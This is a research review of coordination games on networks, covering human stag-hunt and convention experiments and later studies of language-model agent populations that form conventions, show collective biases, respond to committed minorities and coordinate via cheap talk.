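People hunted stag less on circles than in closed groups, but the difference was large only in the lowest-payoff versions. With average payoffs, chance could easily produce the gap observed between the two sets of eight populations (p = 0.19). It is also unclear how many of the lowest-payoff circles ended with everyone hunting hare. Berninghaus and colleagues write in their introduction that all eight did, but in their results that all eight reached that state at some point and four finished there.

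The number of neighbours on the circle made no lasting difference, although best response predicts that all stag survives more easily with four neighbours than with two. If one player on a two-neighbour circle switches to hare by mistake, each of its neighbours sees only half of its own neighbours hunting stag and switches too. With four neighbours, each still sees three out of four hunting stag and keeps hunting it. In the experiment, players with four neighbours chose stag less often at first, and after a few rounds play on the two circles looked alike. But the four-neighbour circles agreed on one action in only about a quarter of the rounds, so most of them had not settled when the session ended.

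### Where best response goes wrong

Best response predicts far less stag hunting than players on the average-payoff circles showed. If players on a circle of eight best respond, a hare hunter converts both its neighbours in the next round. Among the players, 31 per cent started with hare, and at that rate only about one circle in 20 would have no hare hunter at the start. Exact best responders on the other circles would all be hunting hare within three rounds, or would swap between stag and hare forever. In the experiment, four of the eight circles reached all stag and stayed there.

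The players' choices show why. When one neighbour had hunted stag and the other hare, the best response was hare. Players on the average-payoff circle chose it 47 per cent of the time, compared with only 30 per cent in the corresponding closed groups. Players also tended to repeat their own last action. When neighbours on the circle were split, 82 per cent of players who had just hunted hare did so again, while only 20 per cent of those who had just hunted stag switched to hare. Even when both neighbours had hunted hare, only 46 per cent of stag hunters switched.

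Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that this is either inertia or a lasting difference between optimistic and pessimistic players. Foresight may also explain some of it. On the average-payoff circle, players whose neighbours were split chose hare 40 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 per cent in the last ten. That fits people who accept lower payoffs from hunting stag to draw others in, and stop when too few rounds remain to make up the difference. In an earlier study by Berninghaus and Ehrhart, groups were also more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they had more rounds to play. The tactic is more likely to work in a closed group of three, where the other two players respond only to the stag hunter and each other. On a circle, each neighbour also responds to a player the stag hunter doesn't interact with.

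The lattice result is harder to explain, because players on the lattice and on the four-neighbour circle read identical instructions and didn't know which network they were on. Berninghaus and colleagues found that players changed their actions more often on the lattice (14 per cent of decisions) than on the circle (11 per cent), and that players who had seen many changes tended towards hare. They then simulated a million games on each network using the same decision rule. The simulated players changed their actions in 50 per cent of decisions on the lattice and 27 per cent on the circle.

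A likely reason is that the lattice divides like a chessboard. Players on one colour respond only to players on the other, so the two halves can swap actions every round, as two neighbours do when they best respond simultaneously. The four-neighbour circle can't be divided this way because a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. The lattice also has equilibria in which 8 or 12 of the 16 players hunt stag and the rest hunt hare, but no population reached one.

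### Random, small-world and cliquish networks

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, compared circles and random networks with small-world networks, which combine tight local clusters with a few long-range links. Each network had 18 people with four neighbours on average, and the game amounted to a stag hunt with θ = 2/3. People mostly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium in all three kinds of network, and chose its action most often in the small-world networks. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, point out that the comparison rests on ten runs in total and that the differences are small, and they doubt that these are statistically significant.

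Their own experiment used the same θ, with four sessions of 20 people. In each session, participants played 30 rounds on each of four networks, two random and two cliquish, and always had five neighbours. Each cliquish network had four groups of five, and each member was linked to everyone else in their group and to one outsider. This made each group 4/5-cohesive, which was enough for either action to persist in it even if everyone outside played the other.

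In an experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, about 85 per cent of players hunted stag at the start. When simulated best responders started from that share, about 31 percentage points fewer of them hunted stag on the random network than on the other network from round 11 onwards. The human players did equally well on both networks, and nearly all ended up hunting stag. Their chance of choosing stag rose gradually with the share of stag-hunting neighbours instead of jumping at two-thirds, and it also depended on their own last choice. When the researchers put this observed rule into the simulations, the simulations also showed no difference between the networks.

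Cliques did cause some fragmentation. Two of the eight cliquish runs ended with some cliques hunting stag and others hunting hare. Best response predicts more fragmented runs than this, but it correctly predicts that the division falls between cliques.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, network shape again made no difference to whether inexperienced groups reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and experienced players coordinated on it. Their reactions to deviations gave little support to the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant option. The results from circles are mixed as well. Antonioni and colleagues summarise another experiment on circles of eight in which many groups still ended up with everyone choosing stag, and first-round choices strongly influenced the outcome.

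### How doubt circulates

In all these games, links run both ways. An experiment at UNSW Sydney in 2017, with 421 participants, used one-way links instead. Each player chose an action from 1 to 7, and earned, in Australian dollars,

6 + 3 × (lowest action among the player and those the player depends on) − 2 × (player's own action).

Each player earns 13 dollars if everyone chooses 7, and 7 dollars if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while depending on someone who chooses 1 loses 5 dollars.

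In half the designs the dependencies formed a hierarchy, as on a production line. The first player depended on nobody, the second on the first, and so on. In the sparse version each player depended only on the one before, and in the dense version on everyone before. The other half added one link, which made the first player depend on the last and so closed a cycle. These are the average actions in the tenth and final round among groups of six, with ten groups in each design:

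| | No cycle | One link added to close a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Dense | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Without a cycle, there is only one equilibrium, because the first player does best by choosing 7 whatever the others do, so the second does best with 7 too, and so on for each later player. If the network has a cycle, any action that everybody shares is an equilibrium.

The researchers' explanation is that cycles let doubt return to the player who started it. Suppose that everyone plays 7, each player best responds to the last round, and the first player slips once to 5. In the sparse hierarchy, the second player drops to 5 in the next round, then the third, and so on. Each player recovers a round after dropping, so after six rounds everyone is back at 7. In the sparse cycle, the slip passes from the last player back to the first and keeps circulating, so one player is always at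 5. In the dense cycle, the other five players drop to 5 in the round after the slip, the last of them pulls the first player down again, and from the third round after the slip all six play 5 permanently. The dense hierarchy recovers because the slip cannot return to the first player.

Cycle length made no significant difference in the sparse networks. Adding a player who always had reason to choose 7 didn't prevent coordination failure in groups with cycles, whether or not anyone depended on that player. Players learned to predict one another in both kinds of network. By the last round, those in the dense cycle predicted the lowest action around them about as accurately as those in the dense hierarchy, but the actions they correctly predicted were low. In an ordinary coordination game, every link is a cycle of two, so one player's doubt can always spread back to that player.

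### How often people depart from best response

The logit rule predicts that people depart from best response less often when doing so would lower their payoff more. Mäs and Nax (2016) found this pattern in a network experiment, reported in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*. In the experiment, 96 per cent of decisions were best responses to the previous round. Some people departed more often than others, but there was little sign that departures clustered in time or among neighbours.

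Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found instead that departures from best response did not look like logit errors. They ran twelve sessions of 200 rounds, each with 20 people who all played one another. Everyone gained from matching, but some preferred to match on one action and the rest on the other. More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses. People departed from the best response less often when it paid more, but the payoff from the alternative had no effect, and no session had both payoffs affecting choices in the way the logit rule requires.

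People also departed from best responses mostly towards the action their own part of the group preferred. After one departure, a person departed again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after a best response. In exit surveys, some said they had meant to signal their unhappiness with the current convention. Such moves are better described as attempts to change what others do, at the expense of one's own payoff, than as errors.

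The two experiments differ in what people knew. Mäs and Nax's participants did not know the network or the other players' payoffs, so they had little reason to signal. Lim and Neary add that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six possible payoffs, which makes it harder to measure how errors vary with the payoff a player loses by making them.

Both results leave groups far from unanimous. If each of 20 people departs independently 4 per cent of the time, only 44 per cent of rounds contain no departure. In Mäs and Helbing's *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (2020), 96 per cent of decisions fitted a deterministic rule, but allowing for the remaining 4 per cent improved predictions of group behaviour.

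### What 20 or 200 rounds can show

The predictions about risk dominance are about play over an unlimited number of rounds, and Lim and Neary say that no experiment can test them. Suppose 20 people all play one another at θ = 0.7, all start at stag, and best respond except for an error rate of 4 per cent. Stag stops being the best response only when at least six people err in the same round, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds. A group that hunts stag for all 200 rounds of a session therefore fits the model's prediction for that session, even though the model predicts that hare prevails in the long run.

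Small groups leave their starting point sooner than large ones, so experiments on them can test which rule people follow. In a closed group of three at θ = 0.7, a single slip to hare is enough to make best responders abandon stag. In the average-payoff groups, people whose neighbours had both hunted stag chose hare 2 per cent of the time. If they had otherwise best responded, about 70 per cent of groups would have abandoned all stag within 20 rounds, but six of the eight stayed there. This is good evidence that people in small groups don't simply best respond, but it is little evidence about large groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in 1990 that, in a game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, small groups coordinated on the best equilibrium and large groups ended up at the worst.

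Predicting the final convention correctly is also weak evidence for a theory. Lim and Neary used three sets of payoffs, and groups mostly ended on the convention that the theory selects when everyone errs at the same fixed rate. The logit rule predicts the wrong convention in one of the three games. But people in these sessions did not err at a fixed rate, and the theory's prediction is for the long run, not for 200 rounds, so the match may be due to where the groups started.

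### Overturning a convention

In a pure convention game, a sparse circle hinders coordination for a different reason. No option is safer than the others, so a small cluster that agrees on one name has no advantage over a neighbouring cluster that agrees on another. This is why Centola and Baronchelli's ring-like lattices stayed fragmented while their fully mixed groups agreed on one name. Ellison's prediction that a circle speeds up convergence requires a risk-dominant action.

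A committed minority can change a convention that a group has already agreed on. In 2018 Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested this online with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Members were paid when they chose the same name as a partner, and each group first settled on one name. The experimenters then added people who always used a different name and made up 15 to 35 per cent of the group. Minorities below about 25 per cent failed to change the convention, and those that reached that share won over most of the others.

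A quarter is well below the share needed if everyone could see every choice and best-responded to the whole group. In that case, if the options were equally good, nobody would switch until more than half the group had. People in the experiment met one partner at a time, so each saw only a sample of the choices. Suppose each ordinary member uses whichever name came up more often in their last 12 encounters, and tosses a coin if the names are tied. With a committed minority of 20 per cent, a few members will by chance have met the new name more often than the old one. They switch, which makes the new name a little more common for everyone else. In a large group, the process dies out when the committed share is below about 24 per cent and converts everyone when it is higher.

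The threshold falls to 11 per cent with four remembered encounters and approaches one half as memory grows without limit.

### Three slightly random bots

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis tested whether noise could help people escape a bad arrangement. They placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions and sometimes added three bots that made some of their choices at random. Bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, cut groups' median time to solve the task by 55.6 per cent.

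The task was to colour the network so that no two neighbours had the same colour, which is the opposite of matching. A group can still get stuck. For example, with two colours, two linked hubs might both be green while each hub's two other neighbours are blue. Only the link between the hubs clashes, but a hub that switched to blue would clash with two neighbours instead of one. If a hub switches by accident and its two outer neighbours turn green before it switches back, the clash disappears.

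This trap has an exact counterpart in a convention game. Swapping the names of the colours for one hub and for the outer neighbours of the other turns the stuck state into two groups that each agree on a different colour. The result therefore suggests that a little noise could also help people out of fragmentation. It doesn't suggest the same for inefficient coordination, because no colour is safer or better than another, whereas in a stag hunt at θ = 0.7 noise favours hare.

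## Language-model agents on networks

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. To use one as a player, researchers give it a written prompt containing the rules of a game and the player's record so far, then take its next move from the reply. Each agent is usually a separate copy of a model, and its only information about the game comes from the prompt. Experimenters can therefore set an agent's memory to exactly two encounters or ten, which they can't do with people. Most experiments so far used models that newer ones had surpassed by late 2026.

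### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play much the same convention game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. At each step, two agents were paired at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five encounters but left out the fact that its partners came from a larger group.

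Groups agreed on a letter whichever of the four models they ran on. Groups on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, while groups on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, and groups still agreed when they had 26 letters to choose from.

After a single encounter, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always made the best response to it. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had mismatched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. That rule alone would not lead a group to agree on one letter, because two mismatched agents that both switch only swap letters, leaving the number of users of each letter unchanged. Progress toward agreement has to come from agents that weigh several encounters.

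### Preferences that appear only in company

The letters were equally good, but groups settled on some more often than others. In the two-letter version, with Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Their choices were still balanced after one encounter, but by the third they chose M 56 per cent of the time.

Most of the imbalance came from agents that had mismatched twice. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Agents with the reverse history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 85 per cent of the time. Later encounters reinforced the difference, and groups tended to end up on M. Testing the agents individually, without a history, would have shown no preference.

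Sometimes agents have the preference from the start. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and the groups settled on it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can amplify such preferences, override them or create new ones, and that the effect of group size is non-monotonic.

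In a pure convention game this is not a coordination failure, because every letter has the same payoff, and a shared preference even speeds up agreement. It matters more when the options are words with social meaning, such as "he" and "she", and the payoffs don't reflect the differences between them.

### Sixteen agents with three neighbours each

Anyone could meet anyone in those groups. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead put 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on each of eight fixed networks, where each agent had three neighbours and ten letters to choose from. Agents remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters, or about 200 per agent.

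Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the networks decentralised. These had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and mostly tighter clusters. The term "centralised" is slightly misleading, because every agent in these networks has the same number of neighbours. The table gives the share of encounters that ended in a match during the last 50 rounds.

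| Encounters remembered | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.906 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.891 |

Each network has 24 links, so a success rate of 0.852 is consistent with every agent keeping to one letter and three or four links joining agents with different letters. Longer memory also left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and more letters remained on the centralised networks than on the decentralised ones at every memory length.

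Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the harm to inertia, because a long history preserves outdated information. Short memory probably also helps by making agents' choices noisier at the borders between conventions. Suppose an agent has two neighbours who say "wug" and one who says "dax", and it uses whichever name it met more often in the encounters it remembers, tossing a coin if they are tied. It says "dax" 33 per cent of the time with a memory of two encounters, 21 per cent with five and 14 per cent with ten. These more frequent departures from the local majority can let a border drift until one name disappears.

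Longer memory slowed settling on decentralised networks and sped it up on centralised ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if that level was three or four letters. On decentralised networks, agents with a memory of two settled after 419 encounters and those with a memory of ten after 615. On centralised networks, they settled after 926 and 190 encounters respectively. The agents that settled after 190 encounters had locked in to several local conventions, so a designer who measured only speed would have picked one of the more fragmented arrangements.

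On all eight networks, agents that lay on more of the shortest paths between others, and so bridged different parts of the network, matched their partners less often. This effect was larger with a memory of five or ten than with two. Agents whose neighbours were also neighbours of one another did better.

Fictitious play, in which an agent responds to its partners' past choices, predicted the agents' decisions better than reinforcement learning at every memory length. This may be partly because the prompt told agents to work out from their history which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to an instruction to use fictitious play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which made the same choice as Gemini 95 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. This is good evidence that the three models follow a similar rule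 when given the same history, but not that groups of them would reach the same outcome.

### From sixteen agents to a hundred thousand

Querying a model for every move is too expensive for large populations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead uses policies that Flint and colleagues had already extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy lists the probability that the model picks each of two words after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are at most 1,365 histories, so a computer can look up the probabilities for each move. The eleven word pairs included "he" and "she", "old" and "young", and "tall" and "short".

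Passaro and colleagues ran these policies with 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four types of network. In one, any two agents could meet, and in another, each agent had four random neighbours. In the other two, the number of neighbours varied between agents, and the more uneven one had hubs with up to 100 neighbours in a population of 10,000. The researchers counted a run as a consensus once more than 98 per cent of recent encounters were matches.

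For three of the four models, fully mixed populations were fastest and those with four neighbours per agent were slowest. QwQ populations with four neighbours per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, so most of the delay disappears well before a network is dense. Llama was the exception, with the order reversed for three word pairs.

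With Llama's policy, fully mixed populations never agreed on either "young" or "old" at any of the sizes tested, but populations in which each agent had four random neighbours agreed in every run, even with 100,000 agents. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everybody's neighbours before each encounter, the populations again failed to agree. Agreement therefore depends on meeting the same few partners repeatedly, which lets neighbours reach a local agreement that can then spread. Sparse networks helped much less with "more" and "less", another pair on which fully mixed Llama populations failed to agree. They produced agreement in only a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents and in none of the runs with larger populations.

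When agents could reach consensus with either fixed or reshuffled neighbours, fixed neighbours usually slowed them down. Reshuffling cut the typical time to consensus by 14 per cent, because groups of neighbours could no longer keep a local convention that the rest of the population did not share.

The network could change which word won. Fully mixed GPT-4o populations of 5,000 or more always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had four neighbours, 71 per cent of populations of 1,000 settled on "he", as did all populations of 100,000. In Blume's model of noisy choice, the network's shape never affects which equilibrium is selected as the error rate approaches zero. That result does not apply to the language-model agents, because they respond to the order and content of their last five encounters as well as to payoffs. Reversals were rare, occurring in only two of the 42 combinations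 of model and word pair that always reached consensus.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

In the human experiment by Centola and his colleagues, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could change a group's convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured this critical mass in language-model groups and found that it ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B (16 in 24). These extremes are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five. The critical mass also depended on which name the group had adopted as its convention. It was smaller when the model's agents disfavoured that name, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned such a name without any committed agents.

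Passaro and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks of 10,000 agents. The table gives the median critical mass across the word pairs when the committed agents are placed at random.

| Model | Overturning the favoured word, full mixing | Same, four neighbours each | Overturning the other word, full mixing | Same, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
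| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A test in which any agent can meet any other thus overstates the stability of conventions for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but understates it for Llama's favoured words. The table omits three Llama cases in which the starting convention collapsed on its own.

The position of the committed agents mattered more than the type of network. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest neighbours. These figures are nearly the same when measured as shares of link ends, of which each agent has one per neighbour. The best-connected 2.6 per cent of agents hold about 16 per cent of all link ends, and so do the least-connected 35 per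 cent. On the less uneven network, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 per cent of agents, and all three come to about 13 per cent of link ends. The outcome seems to depend on how often ordinary agents meet a committed one, and the number of committed agents needed to reach that frequency depends on their connections.

### Stag hunts with and without a word

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests groups of four agents in a stag hunt that succeeds only if all four take part. When the four ran on different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3), they never hunted stag. When each agent could first send the others a single word, they hunted stag 96.7 per cent of the time. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o and o1-preview also never hunted stag without messages,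 but coordinated perfectly when they could send messages.

Messages don't affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action, so all hare is still an equilibrium when agents can talk. But messages change what each agent expects the others to do. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a version in which each hunter gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Stag is the better choice only if an agent thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will hunt it. An agent that assumed the others chose by coin flip would put that chance at 12.5 per cent and choose hare. If it heard "stag" from all three and thought each was 90 per cent likely to mean it, it would put the chance at 73 per cent.

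Agents that cannot exchange messages do not always settle on hare. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play a unanimous stag hunt for 20 rounds without messages. The copies coordinated on stag regardless of how much they could see of one another's past actions. The payoffs and prompts differed from those of Madmoun and Lahlou, so the comparison is loose, but copies of one model may be more likely than different models to make the same choice. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, too, groups with two agents from each family did better without messages than fully mixed groups.

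Ilami and Heydari also varied who could observe whom, but every agent still played with every other. In the stag hunt and another coordination game, the arrangement of 40 observation links made almost no difference. It mattered in games where agents gain by free-riding or avoiding a crowd. In those games, two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge did worst.

Newer models do not differ much from older ones in two-player coordination games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Coordination rates, averaged over several kinds of coordination game, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between companies. Cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per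 cent. None of the games was played on a network.

### Knowing that something is hidden

El Mir and colleagues asked what happens when agents see only some of the messages. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the agent at the centre saw every message and the others saw only the centre's. The prompt explained these limits in only half of the conditions. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

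| Messages each agent sees | Prompt explains who sees what | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The centre's only (star) | 0% | 80% |

The agents in the two ring conditions received the same words, so missing information cannot explain the gap between 5 and 100 per cent. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who learn that some messages are hidden start to wonder about the agents behind them, while agents who don't suspect this have no such doubts. Similar doubts arise in the email game, where two generals fail to launch an attack they both want because they are unsure what the other knows.

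The comparison has a weakness, though, because the prompts that omitted the limits also omitted the number of players. An agent in the ring may have believed that the two neighbours it heard from were the only other hunters. Even when agents saw everyone's messages, they hunted stag together in 70 per cent of rounds with one prompt and 100 per cent with the other. The experiment shows that the description of the network can affect coordination as much as the network itself, but it does not isolate the effect of the agents' reasoning about hidden messages.

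### When messages cannot be trusted

El Mir and colleagues also tested groups in which one agent always announced stag and then hunted hare. This made a unanimous stag hunt impossible, so the best response for the other three was hare. In the first round, 98 per cent of their choices were stag, as expected if they believed the announcement. The figure fell to 43 per cent in the second round and was still 38 per cent in the fifth.

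The models differed in ways the averages do not show. With four players, agents on Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually switched to hare for good after the first disappointment, while agents on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept returning to stag. In the original groups, the models that switched earned 2.42 per round and those that did not earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues regard these as two stable types, but GPT-4o's behavior varied with group size. It always switched in groups of four, but in groups of five and six it switched permanently in fewer than half of the trials.

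The agents that kept hunting stag resemble the participants Berninghaus and colleagues arranged in circles, who often stayed with stag when hare was the best response. Persisting can help if the others may still switch to stag, but here it could not, because one of them never would.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Agents took turns and saw the reported choices of those before them. The experimenters' software reversed some agents' choices, and later agents saw only the reversed choices, which were also the ones that counted. In groups of five, a hunt needed three stag hunters to succeed.

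With one agent in five affected, 97 per cent of hunts succeeded, compared with 12 per cent when four in five were affected. Most of this drop comes directly from the software reversing choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. Based on the agents' original choices, 78 per cent of the hunts would still have succeeded. This figure may overstate how robust the agents are, because the prompt told them that their goal was to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

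The agents' choices were close to a best response to what they saw. Hunting hare earned 2, a successful stag hunt earned 4 and a failed one earned 0, so stag was worth choosing if the hunt had at least an even chance of success. That requires each of the other four agents to hunt stag with a probability of about 39 per cent. Liu and colleagues estimated this probability from the reported actions and compared each decision with the choice implied by such a threshold. The two matched in 83 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the method of estimation, but in only about 62 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest and smallest model.

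### Does one noise parameter describe these agents?

The models of noisy choice sum up an agent's limits in one number, β. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured a version of it for ten language models. They gave an agent a list of everyone else's current opinion, labelled with letters such as k and z, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

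½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. This is the logit curve in another form. If x is the share holding the first opinion, then m = 2x − 1 and the formula becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−4β(x − ½))).

That is the response curve used earlier to calculate waiting times, with θ = ½ and 4β in place of βK.

When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Unanimity in a group of N needs a β of about ½ ln N. Once everyone agrees, an agent who reconsiders dissents with a probability of about exp(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is N exp(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues found that β mostly fell as groups grew. It became too low for unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still high enough at 1,000. Agents can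 still coordinate when β is too low for unanimity. In a group of 80 GPT-4o agents, β is about 2.2, and nearly 99 per cent of members agree at any moment.

It is less clear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the decline to the way models read long lists. In its tests, agents always recognised a strong majority (m = 0.5) at every group size, and only weak majorities became harder to detect as groups grew. If that is right, no single β fits a large group. With β = 1, agents would have a 73 per cent chance of following a majority of m = 0.5, but in the tests they always did. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents.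 A β measured in a small group is therefore not a safe guide to a large one unless that model has been tested in large groups.

Preferences for particular words are a bigger problem for the one-number description. De Marzo and colleagues had to swap the labels at random to remove these preferences, and when the labels were "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was so strong that even swapping did not restore the curve. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* accounts for preferences by adding a second number, a bias, which tended to shrink as groups grew.

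In stag hunt terms, a constant bias moves θ away from ½, so the favoured word behaves like a risk-dominant action even though both words pay the same. This explains why some conventions collapse without any committed agents. Suppose the bias moves θ to 0.3, and a large, fully mixed population with no committed agents starts on the disfavoured word. The population stays on that word if β is above about 2.75 and drifts to the favoured word if β is lower.

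Two numbers are still not enough to describe an agent whose preference depends on history. The Llama 3.1 agents that chose between Q and M showed no bias in their first two encounters but a clear one in their third. Passaro and colleagues instead used the full table of up to 1,365 histories, which predicts more than β can but applies only to one model, one pair of words and one wording of the prompt.

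*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the logit rule directly on networks. It ran about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents, in which agents exchanged short messages about mathematics problems or political statements. Each link was friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt told agents which kind of neighbour had sent each message. The rule had a separate leaning for each agent and question, plus one β for all social influence, and it assumed that unfriendly neighbours repel as strongly as friendly ones attract. On a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, the rule scored 78 per cent at predicting the next opinions of GPT-4o mini agents on political statements, but 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B agents on the same statements.

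Using separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links raised the accuracy to between 75 and 86 per cent for all four models on new questions. Friendly neighbours attracted strongly, while unfriendly ones repelled weakly or even attracted a little. Every link in an ordinary coordination game is friendly, so this failure of the single β may matter less there. Another departure would still apply, because neighbours with the correct answer had more influence on the mathematics problems than those with the wrong one. An agent's response therefore depends on what its neighbours say as well as on how many agree.

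The improved rule also worked for a group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest models in any of these experiments, predicting the next opinion with about 80 per cent accuracy. When El and colleagues used it to forecast whole discussions from the opening opinions, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent on political statements and 67 per cent on mathematics. Some of this error is unavoidable, because groups of identical agents with the same question and network often ended up in different states when rerun.

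None of these estimates tests the logit rule's prediction that agents make fewer errors when errors reduce their payoffs more. The agents in the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues and of El and colleagues earned nothing for agreeing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did award points, and fitted a logit rule to the choices, but a match always earned 100 points and a mismatch always lost 50. For now, β measures how readily a given model follows the majority it sees. Testing whether it also measures sensitivity to payoffs would require multiplying the points by ten and counting the errors again.
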